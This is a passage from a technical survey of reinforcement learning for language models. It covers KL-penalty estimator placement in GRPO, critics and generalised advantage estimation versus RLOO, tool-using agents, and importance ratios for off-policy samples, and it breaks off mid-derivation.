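GRPO adds the penalty, β times K3, to the loss that the optimiser minimises. Automatic differentiation then works out how K3 changes with the network's weights. K3 is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is not generally an unbiased estimate of the divergence's gradient.

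Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show why it doesn't. Let *k*(*y*) be any estimator whose average is the divergence. The weights affect this average in two ways, because they change both the value of *k* for a given response and how often the policy writes that response. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)\,k(y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k(y)]}_{\text{penalty in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]}_{\text{penalty in the reward}}.$$

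Automatic differentiation treats the sampled response as fixed, so a penalty in the loss supplies only the first term of the gradient. A penalty in the reward supplies only the second term, and the correct gradient generally needs both.

Suppose the policy in the example has one parameter, the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The true gradient of the divergence is −0.347, which is negative because making A more likely would bring the policy closer to the reference model. The table shows the expected gradient for each placement.

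| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.347 | 0 | −0.347 |
| K2 | −0.077 | −0.347 | −0.424 |
| K3 | −0.047 | −0.300 | −0.347 |

K1's own gradient is the gradient of the log-probability, which averages zero by the baseline identity. This is why K1 is correct in the reward, and also why it gives no penalty on average when placed in the loss. In the loss it only adds noise, here +0.5 or −0.5 per sample, and raising β makes the noise larger.

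K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct when it is used in the loss. The gradient of half the squared log-ratio is the log-ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, which is the same term K1 contributes when it is used in the reward.

### What K3 in the loss optimises

K3 in the loss has a different target. Differentiating it multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by 1 − *u*, and the average works out as

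$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla K_3]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. Most papers call the divergence in *J* the reverse KL and the swapped one the forward KL, but Tang and Munos use the names the other way round. Both divergences are zero only when the policy matches the reference model, so K3 in the loss still pulls the policy in roughly the right direction. Its expected effect is the same as training the policy to imitate the reference model's next-token probabilities.

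The pull comes entirely from *u* − 1, the term meant to reduce noise. Tang and Munos multiply this term by an arbitrary constant λ. The estimate of the divergence stays unbiased for any λ, but its gradient in the loss becomes λ times the gradient of the swapped divergence, so the penalty disappears at λ = 0 and doubles at λ = 2.

Combined with a reward, the swapped divergence leads to a different best policy,

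$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^*-r(y)},$$

where *r* is the reward and the constant λ* makes the probabilities sum to one. For the earlier example with three responses (reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and rewards 0, 1 and 2), the two penalties give these policies:

| β | Penalty | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the divergence in *J* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
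| 1 | swapped divergence | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | the divergence in *J* | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | swapped divergence | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

At β = 1 the swapped penalty lets the policy move further towards the best response, and at β = 0.1 it preserves more variety. Because the same β has different effects under the two placements, an engineer who switches between them has to tune it again.

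Using K3 instead of K1 to report the divergence is an *estimator choice*. Using K3 in the loss is an *artefact*, because it changes the optimum of *J* and cannot be derived from *J*. One could defend it by writing the swapped divergence into the objective. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive losses for both directions in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* and treat the direction as a design decision. Tang and Munos call the common implementation a bug, because the people who wrote it intended to use the divergence in *J*.

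### Why K3 in the reward is worse

Putting K3 in the reward gives the part of the gradient that is missing when K3 is in the loss. For a single token, that part is the gradient of the divergence in *J* minus the gradient of the same divergence with its arguments swapped. In the example it is −0.347 + 0.300 = −0.047, so most of the penalty's gradient cancels.

When the policy is further from the reference model, putting K3 in the reward can give a gradient with the wrong sign. Suppose the policy writes A 10% of the time, while the reference model still writes it 80% of the time. The true gradient is −0.323, which would make A more common, but K3 in the reward gives +0.377, which makes A even rarer.

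This happens because K3 is never negative, so subtracting it from the reward can only discourage the token the policy has just written, even if the policy writes that token too rarely. K1 is negative for tokens that the policy underuses, so subtracting it encourages them.

### The effect on later tokens

A response has many tokens, and each one affects the text that follows. Suppose both models begin a response with X or Y, each half the time. After X, their probabilities for the next token differ as in the first example, with a divergence of 0.223, and after Y they agree. All of the divergence follows X, so the correct gradient makes X less likely. Its size with respect to the log-odds of X is 0.25 × 0.223 = 0.056. A penalty in the loss contributes nothing to this gradient, because the models agree about the first token.

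The correct gradient for a whole response therefore weights each token by the log-ratios from that token onwards (with $\ell_s$ and $h_t$ as defined above):

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

K1 in the reward produces this sum, provided that each token's return includes the penalties on later tokens. Losses computed token by token keep only the term *s* = *t*, so K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single token but an incomplete one for a whole response. The gradient of K3 in the loss resembles that of a sum of swapped divergences, one per token, measured on text that the policy wrote, and it is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

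### Experiments with the placements

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a bandit with 100 actions. When the only goal was to reduce the divergence, K1 in the loss increased it, because the policy drifted at random. K3 in the loss reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, K3 in the loss converged to the best policy for the swapped divergence.

Shah and colleagues compared the four K1 and K3 placements at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, using RLOO and samples from the current policy.

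| Placement | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K3 in the loss | swapped divergence, token by token | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but 0.1 for Llama |
| K3 in the reward | biased, sometimes with the wrong sign | partial or complete collapse at every β |

When K1 in the loss didn't destabilise training, the results resembled those of a run with no penalty, as the mathematics implies. K3 in the loss was probably stable because it does pull the policy towards the reference model, and its expected gradient is bounded. For each token's logit (its score before the network converts scores to probabilities), that gradient is the policy's probability for the token minus the reference model's, which always lies between −1 and 1.

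Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gain was 6.21% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). A relative gain of 19% would take a score of 40% to about 48%.

Shah and colleagues also tested Qwen at β = 0.1 with the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for both K1 and K3. Both versions beat K3 in the loss alone. K3 in both places did best on the science questions, and K1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics. This is good evidence that a correct gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

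It is less clear which error in the gradient causes the difference. Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, and found similar curves of reward against divergence for K3 in the loss and for the correct gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two divergences to be nearly equal. When *u* is close to 1, the weights 1 − *u* and −log *u* are almost the same. A larger β should keep the policy even closer, yet Shah and colleagues found a clear gap at β = 0.05.

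One possible explanation for the gap is that Shah and colleagues compared the placements at equal β, which imposes different constraints, rather than at equal divergence. Another is the missing effect on later tokens. Testing K2 in the loss would help separate this effect from that of the swapped arguments, because K2 corrects only the swapped arguments, but they did not test it. They measured the policies' entropy and the swapped divergence, and concluded that neither explained the gap.

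The choice matters more when the policy is far from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. With K3 in the loss, training made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster, and subtracting a baseline helped further.

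### Training on older samples

Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old. None of the four placements then has the correct expected gradient, because the averages above are taken over samples from the current policy.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, with samples delayed by 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilised it, but K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward did not. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at a delay of 10, and K1 in the reward again gave higher final scores than K3 in the loss on every test. The ranking of the placements therefore held with old samples, even though the theory no longer favours any of them in that setting.

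### Repairs

Replacing K3 with K2 is the smallest change for code that keeps the penalty in the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that GRPO's implementation may be based on principles for estimating a value, without accounting for the penalty's role as a loss. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which trains models to cite evidence, reports more stable training and better results after switching GRPO from K3 to K2. The verl library offers a hybrid that reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient.

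*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) switched to K2 for an additional reason. It applies the penalty to a whole response at once, so the log-ratio can be large, and K3 contains the exponential of the log-ratio. If the reference model's log-probability exceeds the policy's by 20, K3 is about 485 million and K2 is 200.

Zhang and colleagues correct K3 itself. GRPO draws responses from an older policy, and they multiply K3 by *w*, the current policy's probability of the token divided by the older policy's. This is the standard correction for samples from another distribution, but here it also repairs the gradient. The product *wu* is the reference model's probability divided by the older policy's, which doesn't depend on the current weights. Differentiating *w*K3 therefore leaves

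$$\nabla(wK_3)=w\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

When the two policies are equal, *w* is 1 and this is K2's gradient. The correction is thus useful even with perfectly fresh samples.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes the same change to GRPO as one of several that made long training runs stable. It traces the problem with plain K3 to tokens to which the policy gives a much lower probability than the reference model does. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, plain K3 weights that token's gradient by −499 whenever it is sampled. The corrected version weights it by −6.2. The penalty still applies token by token, so it omits each token's effect on later ones.

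Moving K1 back into the reward would include that effect, but this can fail under GRPO. Shah and colleagues' tests with fresh samples used RLOO, which only subtracts a baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, and a penalty inside the reward changes that divisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using GRPO with K1 in the reward, and all three collapsed. The paper proposes computing GRPO's advantage from the original reward and then, for each token, subtracting β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards.

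The table shows the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over the paper's six benchmarks.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Penalty subtracted after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

The correction helped the largest model most, but the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the incomplete penalty in the loss.

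## Tokens or whole responses as actions, and the need for a value network

Each token affects the text that follows it, and the correct gradient of the KL penalty has to include that effect. The same effect matters when a reward for the whole response is used to train the model's choice of each token. PPO treats each token as an action and trains a critic to evaluate unfinished responses, while RLOO treats the whole response as one action and uses no critic.

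### Why both formulations have the same gradient

The token-level formulation is a Markov decision process, which means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state (the prompt and the text so far, $h_t$) and the action (the next token, $y_t$). The response-level formulation is a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context.

With tokens as actions, the policy gradient weights each token by the return from that point on. If the only reward is a final score *r* and the discount factor is 1, this return equals *r* at every position, so *r* comes out of the sum:

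$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)=r\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)=r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the bandit's estimate, so the two estimates agree for every sampled response, not only on average. The last step relies on deterministic transitions, which make the probability of a response the product of its token probabilities.

A KL penalty inside the reward gives each token its own reward of $-\beta\ell_t$. The token-level return leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens, while the bandit's return includes them. By the baseline identity, those earlier penalties contribute nothing to the gradient on average. The two formulations still have the same objective and expected gradient, and their gradient estimates differ only in noise.

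Choosing between tokens and whole responses as actions is therefore a choice of estimator, which in practice determines the available baselines. A bandit's baseline can depend on the prompt, while a token-level baseline can also depend on the text generated so far.

Suppose that a 1,000-token answer is right half the time, with a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and that the first token determines whether it is right. With a baseline of 0.5 for the prompt, every token gets a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, although 999 of them make no difference. If the baseline came from a perfect critic instead, it would match the reward after the first token, and the other 999 weights would be zero. If the tokens' gradients are about equal in size, this removes 99.9% of the variance. But if the last token determines the outcome, the critic can't predict it before then and removes none of the variance.

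### What a discount would do to length

A discount factor γ below 1 reduces a final score *r* on a response of *T* tokens to $\gamma^{T-1}r$. At γ = 0.99, this leaves 37% of the score for a 100-token response and 0.7% for a 500-token response.

Discounting favours short answers when scores are positive and long ones when they are negative, because delay shrinks both rewards and penalties. This is a problem for a learned reward, which includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The constant is harmless only when γ is 1. With a discount, subtracting 5 from every score for a prompt could change the best answer from a short one to a long one.

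Correctness rewards of 1 and 0 don't have this problem, and there a discount can be useful. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, write *p* for a policy's probability of success and *L* for the average length of its successful responses. When γ is close to 1, the discounted objective is approximately

$$J_\gamma\approx p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big].$$

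For any finite set of policies, there is provably a threshold for the discount factor γ above which the best policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses.

Below the threshold, a discount can reduce accuracy. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and always writes 1,000 tokens, while another is right 80% of the time and always writes 500. At γ = 0.9999 the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.76. At γ = 0.999 the scores are 0.33 and 0.49, so training would favour the less accurate policy. The two policies score equally at about γ = 0.99976.

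Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the correctness reward, and counted only reasoning tokens towards the delay. This made responses to mathematics problems substantially shorter at about the same accuracy. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that too low a discount factor on the correctness reward made models quickly give up on approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

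A discount factor of 1 is *required* because *J* counts the reward in full, however long the response is. A lower factor defines a different objective, which may be sensible if long answers are expensive.

### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

The simplest way to train a critic *V* is to minimise the squared error between its prediction at every prefix of a response and the final reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) points out that when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the ideal prediction is the probability that the policy will succeed from that prefix.

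PPO converts these predictions into advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). The first step is to compute the temporal-difference error, which is the change in the critic's prediction after one action, plus any reward received:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t).$$

The value of a finished response is zero, because no more reward can follow. The second step works backwards from the end and adds up the errors, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later ones:

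$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

For example, take a solution with four steps (each standing for one token), a final reward of 1 and γ = 1. The policy makes a mistake in the second step and corrects it in the third.

| Step | Critic's prediction before the step | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
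|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.5 |
| 2 (mistake) | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.025 | 0.4 |
| 3 (correction) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At λ = 1 every prediction except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$A_t=\big[V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)\big]+\big[V(h_{t+2})-V(h_{t+1})\big]+\dots+\big[R-V(h_T)\big]=R-V(h_t).$$

The critic is then only a baseline. If its predictions are bad, the gradient estimate is noisier but still right on average.

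At λ = 1 the mistake in the example gets an advantage of 0.4, because this solution recovered. If the critic is accurate, only 20% of solutions recover from that mistake. In the other 80% the mistake gets −0.6, so its average advantage is −0.4. At λ = 0 it gets −0.4 every time, which is why a lower λ reduces noise.

But suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.7 after the mistake instead of 0.2. At λ = 0 the mistake then always gets an advantage of +0.1, and more sampling doesn't correct this. The choice of λ doesn't affect the expected gradient if the critic is exact, but any λ below 1 can change it if the critic is learned.

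The bias grows with length because only the last temporal-difference error contains the reward, and its weight for a token *n* positions earlier is $\lambda^n$. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the common setting of λ = 0.95 leaves a weight of about 0.006 after 100 tokens. In a response of several thousand tokens, the advantage estimates for nearly all tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's own predictions. No derivation from *J* gives a fixed value of 0.95 for responses of every length, so that setting is an *artefact*.

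### RLOO: a baseline without a network

With *K* responses to a prompt, RLOO's baseline and advantage for response *i* are

$$b_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j,\qquad A_i=R_i-b_i.$$

RLOO's baseline for response *i* is the mean reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Those responses are independent of response *i*, so subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline's expected value is the value of the prompt, which a perfect critic would predict before the first token. RLOO thus replaces the critic's first prediction with the mean of a small sample, and uses that mean for every token in the response.

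Using the plain mean of all *K* rewards instead only scales the gradient by (*K* − 1)/*K*, because the other rewards sum to $(K-1)b_i$:

$$R_i-\frac{R_i+(K-1)\,b_i}{K}=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the leave-one-out advantages are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓, while subtracting the plain mean gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

Increasing the group size soon stops improving the baseline much. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calculates the effect for a task that the policy solves half the time. Going from 8 to 16 responses per prompt reduces the baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13, but with a fixed number of responses per batch it also halves the number of different prompts. Extra responses still average out other noise in the gradient, though methods with a critic can benefit from this too.

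### The 2024 case against the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues ran the best-known experiments against PPO's critic. They argued that reinforcement-learning researchers developed low-variance estimators for policies that start from random or weak initialisations. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradients should be much less noisy. If so, it makes little sense to accept bias from a critic to reduce the noise further.

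They tested this by training a Llama-7B model with PPO at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, on the Anthropic-HH dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward was highest at λ = 1, the unbiased setting, and fell steadily as λ fell.

They then compared complete methods, using Pythia-6.9B on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and both models on Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers on 1,000 test prompts. The last column gives the Llama model's average answer length in tokens.

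| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Length, HH Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| Whole response, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| Tokens, critic as baseline only (λ = 1) | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
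| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points. In the rows in between, switching from tokens to whole responses, with one response per prompt in both cases, added only 0.3 to 3 points. Most of the gain on Llama came from turning PPO into a plain policy gradient with λ = 1. RLOO's extra responses per prompt, which take more time to generate, brought further gains on all three tests.

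The comparison between the third and fourth rows also suggests that the critic was poor. A good critic should predict the reward better than a running average over all prompts, since its inputs include the prompt and the partial answer. Yet the method with the critic did slightly worse on every test. So the results are good evidence against the critics PPO trained in these runs, but weaker evidence against critics in general.

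There are other reasons for caution. The PPO-trained Llama model averaged only 16.5 tokens per answer, barely a quarter of RLOO's length. That looks more like a training failure than a strong baseline. GPT-4 made all the judgements, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check how well they matched human preferences. They also used a context of 512 tokens during supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, so the experiments provide little evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

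Venkatraman and colleagues argue that this and several later studies compared λ = 1 only with values so low that little of the final reward reached early tokens. In their own test on reasoning tasks of up to 8,192 tokens, they chose λ = 0.999888, at which the first token of the longest response still receives 40% of the final reward. This setting clearly beat λ = 1, so the small bias it introduced was worth accepting there, unlike the much larger bias in earlier tests.

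### Rewards for individual tokens

Treating tokens as actions is equivalent to treating whole responses as actions when there is one final score. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) argue that this sparse reward is the real weakness of PPO in RLHF, because PPO needs a reward at each step but gets a learned reward only on the last token.

Reinforced Token Optimization first trains a model with DPO, which fits a policy directly to the comparisons. It then rewards each token in proportion to how much more likely the token is under the DPO model than under the reference model, and runs PPO on those rewards. The method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, two automated tests of chat quality. It also matched PPO's results with an eighth of the data.

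The theory of potential-based shaping helps to explain why such rewards needn't distort the objective. Suppose the DPO model is exactly π*, the best policy under the KL penalty. Averaging over the ways in which the reference model could finish a partial response, define

$$V^*(h_t)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid h_t\big].$$

From the formula for π*, the reward on each token is then

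$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)}=V^*(h_{t+1})-V^*(h_t),$$

with *r* in place of $V^*$ once the response is complete. Summed over the response, the rewards give $r(x,y)-V^*(x)$, which is the original score minus a constant for the prompt. In this ideal case the token rewards are an *estimator choice*, because they spread the same reward over the response without changing the best policy.

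A trained DPO model only approximates π*, so its token rewards add up to a different learned reward. The comparison with PPO therefore changes both the reward itself and where it arrives, so the gains can't be attributed to timing alone.

### Better critics for long reasoning

Methods without a critic have since become the default for language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that they match or exceed PPO in practice and use far fewer computing resources. But several groups have shown that PPO's poor results on long reasoning are due in large part to how the critic was trained.

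Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students. Plain PPO scored 5, and DAPO, a strong method without a critic, scored 50. Their repaired version of PPO scored 60. They then removed one repair at a time:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| No length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Same λ for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages | 33 |
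| No pre-training of the critic | 11 |

Pre-training the critic on responses from a fixed policy mattered most, since the PPO critic had started as a copy of the reward model. The second repair used λ = 1 for the critic's training targets and a lower λ for the policy. The third replaced 0.95 with

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T},$$

where *T* is the length of the response. With their α of 0.05, the weight on the reward fades over about 5% of the response, however long it is. The full method also included an extra loss that imitates correct answers, worth about 6 points, so its lead over DAPO doesn't measure the critic alone.

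More recent work relies less on the critic's intermediate predictions. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, set α to 1.5, so the first token still receives about half of the final reward. They also found two reasons why critics for long reasoning start badly:

- **Missing examples.** Of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens, only 5% were correct, so a critic trained on them hardly ever saw a long answer succeed. Later in training, 62% of such responses were correct. Adding responses from stronger policies to the critic's pre-training data gave better predictions and faster learning.
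- **One dominant layer.** The critic's new output layer had only 2,048 parameters, but it produced over 99% of the squared gradient at first. The usual limit on gradient size then shrank the updates to the rest of the network as well. A smaller initialisation and a looser limit helped.

With these changes, a method with a critic beat a modern version of GRPO at every model size tested, from 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. The average benchmark score rose from 76.4 to 80.5 for a 35-billion-parameter model and from 85.1 to 87.3 for the largest. About 1.5 points of the 35-billion-parameter model's gain came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty, but the largest model gained without that. Each update took 27% to 40% longer. The experiments didn't systematically measure how much results vary between training runs.

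The critic made a bigger difference when the policy wrote only one response per prompt, which rules out RLOO and GRPO. With the critic, the 35-billion-parameter model reached 80.9, while two methods that use batch averages peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 before declining. A batch average gives the same advantage to a failure on an easy problem as to one on a very hard problem, whereas a critic gives failure on the very hard problem an advantage close to zero because it had already predicted it.

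Smaller experiments are less favourable to the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with only 20 steps of critic pre-training. An ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and did clearly worse on Sudoku. When they gave the critic information that the policy didn't have, such as the solved Sudoku grid, it beat the group mean on all of these tasks.

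Giving the critic the solution doesn't bias the gradient at λ = 1, because a baseline may use any information that is independent of the next token, given the text so far. That includes the puzzle's solution, the other responses in the group and their rewards, but not the rest of the response being judged.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO critics can distinguish between responses, but their predictions hardly change between states within the same response. Ordinary accuracy measures could miss this failure. Such a critic requires as many resources as a good one but provides little more than RLOO's single number per prompt. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tries to improve critics by having them write out their reasoning before giving a value.

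### Tool use and tasks with many turns

When an agent searches the web or runs code, it writes some text, receives a result, and continues. The result depends partly on the outside world, so transitions are no longer deterministic. The same query may return a useful page one day and an error the next.

The policy gradient doesn't require deterministic transitions, because the environment's probabilities don't depend on the policy's weights. Multiplying the final reward by the log-probability gradients of the agent's own tokens still gives the correct gradient on average. But the whole transcript is no longer a single action by the policy, because some of its tokens came from tools, and the code has to leave those out. *Li²SAO* (2026), for example, excludes them from both the policy and critic losses. Including them in the policy loss would bias the gradient, since the baseline identity covers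 only tokens sampled from the policy.

A critic can help more when an agent's success depends on what a search returns. Suppose a search returns a useful page half the time, and the agent answers correctly 90% of the time with the page and 10% without it. With a baseline of 0.5 for the task, every correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5, whether or not the search found the page. With a critic that reads the search result, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.1 if the search found the page and 0.9 if it didn't. For the tokens after the search, the variance of the advantages falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

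An agent's earlier actions also determine what it sees later. If it searches well but answers carelessly, it fails, and the final reward discourages both the search and the answer. *TRACE* (2026) describes the problem as a single reward supervising a long series of different decisions without showing which turns made success more likely. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) makes the same criticism of group-based methods such as GRPO. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) add in *RAGEN-2* that sparse rewards can't distinguish reasoning that responds to the situation from a fixed template that happens to succeed.

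Using groups also causes practical problems. Some agent tasks take far longer than others, and a method that compares several attempts has to wait for the slowest. Such a method also can't be used in environments that allow only one attempt.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore went back to using a critic, with one attempt per task. Their version of GAE skips tool output, connecting the last token of one action to the first token of the next. Skipping it would make no difference at λ = 1, because the critic's predictions in between cancel. At λ = 0.999, including a tool result of 2,000 tokens would cut the weight on the final reward to 14% of what it is when the result is skipped.

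They compared their method with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and applied the same rule for discarding outdated tokens to both methods.

| Test | GRPO | Critic, one attempt per task |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with Python | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME, with Python | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025, with Python | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench, with Python | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 27.0% | 29.8% |

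Replacing the critic with a running average of each prompt's last eight rewards gave worse results. Hou and colleagues also report that the method is used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

They assign a value to each token and found that one value per step worked less well, whereas *TRACE* treats the boundaries between tool calls as the natural places to assign credit. It isn't settled whether agents need a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains agents with one attempt per task and no critic, and reports stable results over long runs, on large models and with outdated samples. It was one of the two methods that declined in Shen, Cheng and colleagues' comparison at 35 billion parameters, but that covered only single-turn reasoning.

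## Reusing old samples: importance ratios, clipping and trust regions

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, but every update to the weights changes that policy. Responses sampled before the update are then off-policy, and the gradient computed from them is biased. Importance ratios correct for the difference between the old and new policies, and PPO's clipping is meant to keep that difference small enough for the correction to work.

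### Why samples become off-policy

Much of the delay between generating responses and training on them is deliberate. Training code usually generates a large batch of responses, divides it into smaller batches and updates the weights after each one, which makes better use of the hardware. At the fourth update, the responses come from a policy that is three updates old. Some code also trains on the same responses several times. Generating new responses during training adds to the delay.

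Samples can be off-policy even without a delay, because most systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs load the same weights but do the arithmetic in different orders and at different precision, so they assign different probabilities to the same token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B's generation software produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but the training software assigned the highest probability after "states", 56%, to a colon with a line break. Such large disagreements are rare. In a run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1, which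 is a factor of 2.7 in probability. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model uses.

### The importance ratio

Let μ be the policy that generated the responses and π the policy that the code is updating. An average over π's responses can be rewritten as a weighted average over μ's:

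$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=\sum_y\mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\Big].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. If π is twice as likely as μ to produce a response, each sample of that response counts double. The identity is exact as long as μ gives nonzero probability to every response that π can produce.

For a whole response, the ratio is the product of the token ratios $\rho_t=\pi(y_t\mid h_t)/\mu(y_t\mid h_t)$, which is extremely noisy. If every token in a 1,000-token response were 1% more probable under $\pi$ than under $\mu$, the response would get a weight of about 21,000, compared with about 0.00004 if every token were 1% less probable. A few responses would dominate the gradient.

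Most training code therefore uses an approximation. Write η(π) for the expected reward under π. When all the token ratios are close to 1, their product minus 1 is close to the sum of their individual differences from 1, so

$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\Big(\prod_t\rho_t-1\Big)\Big]\approx\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big]=L(\pi).$$

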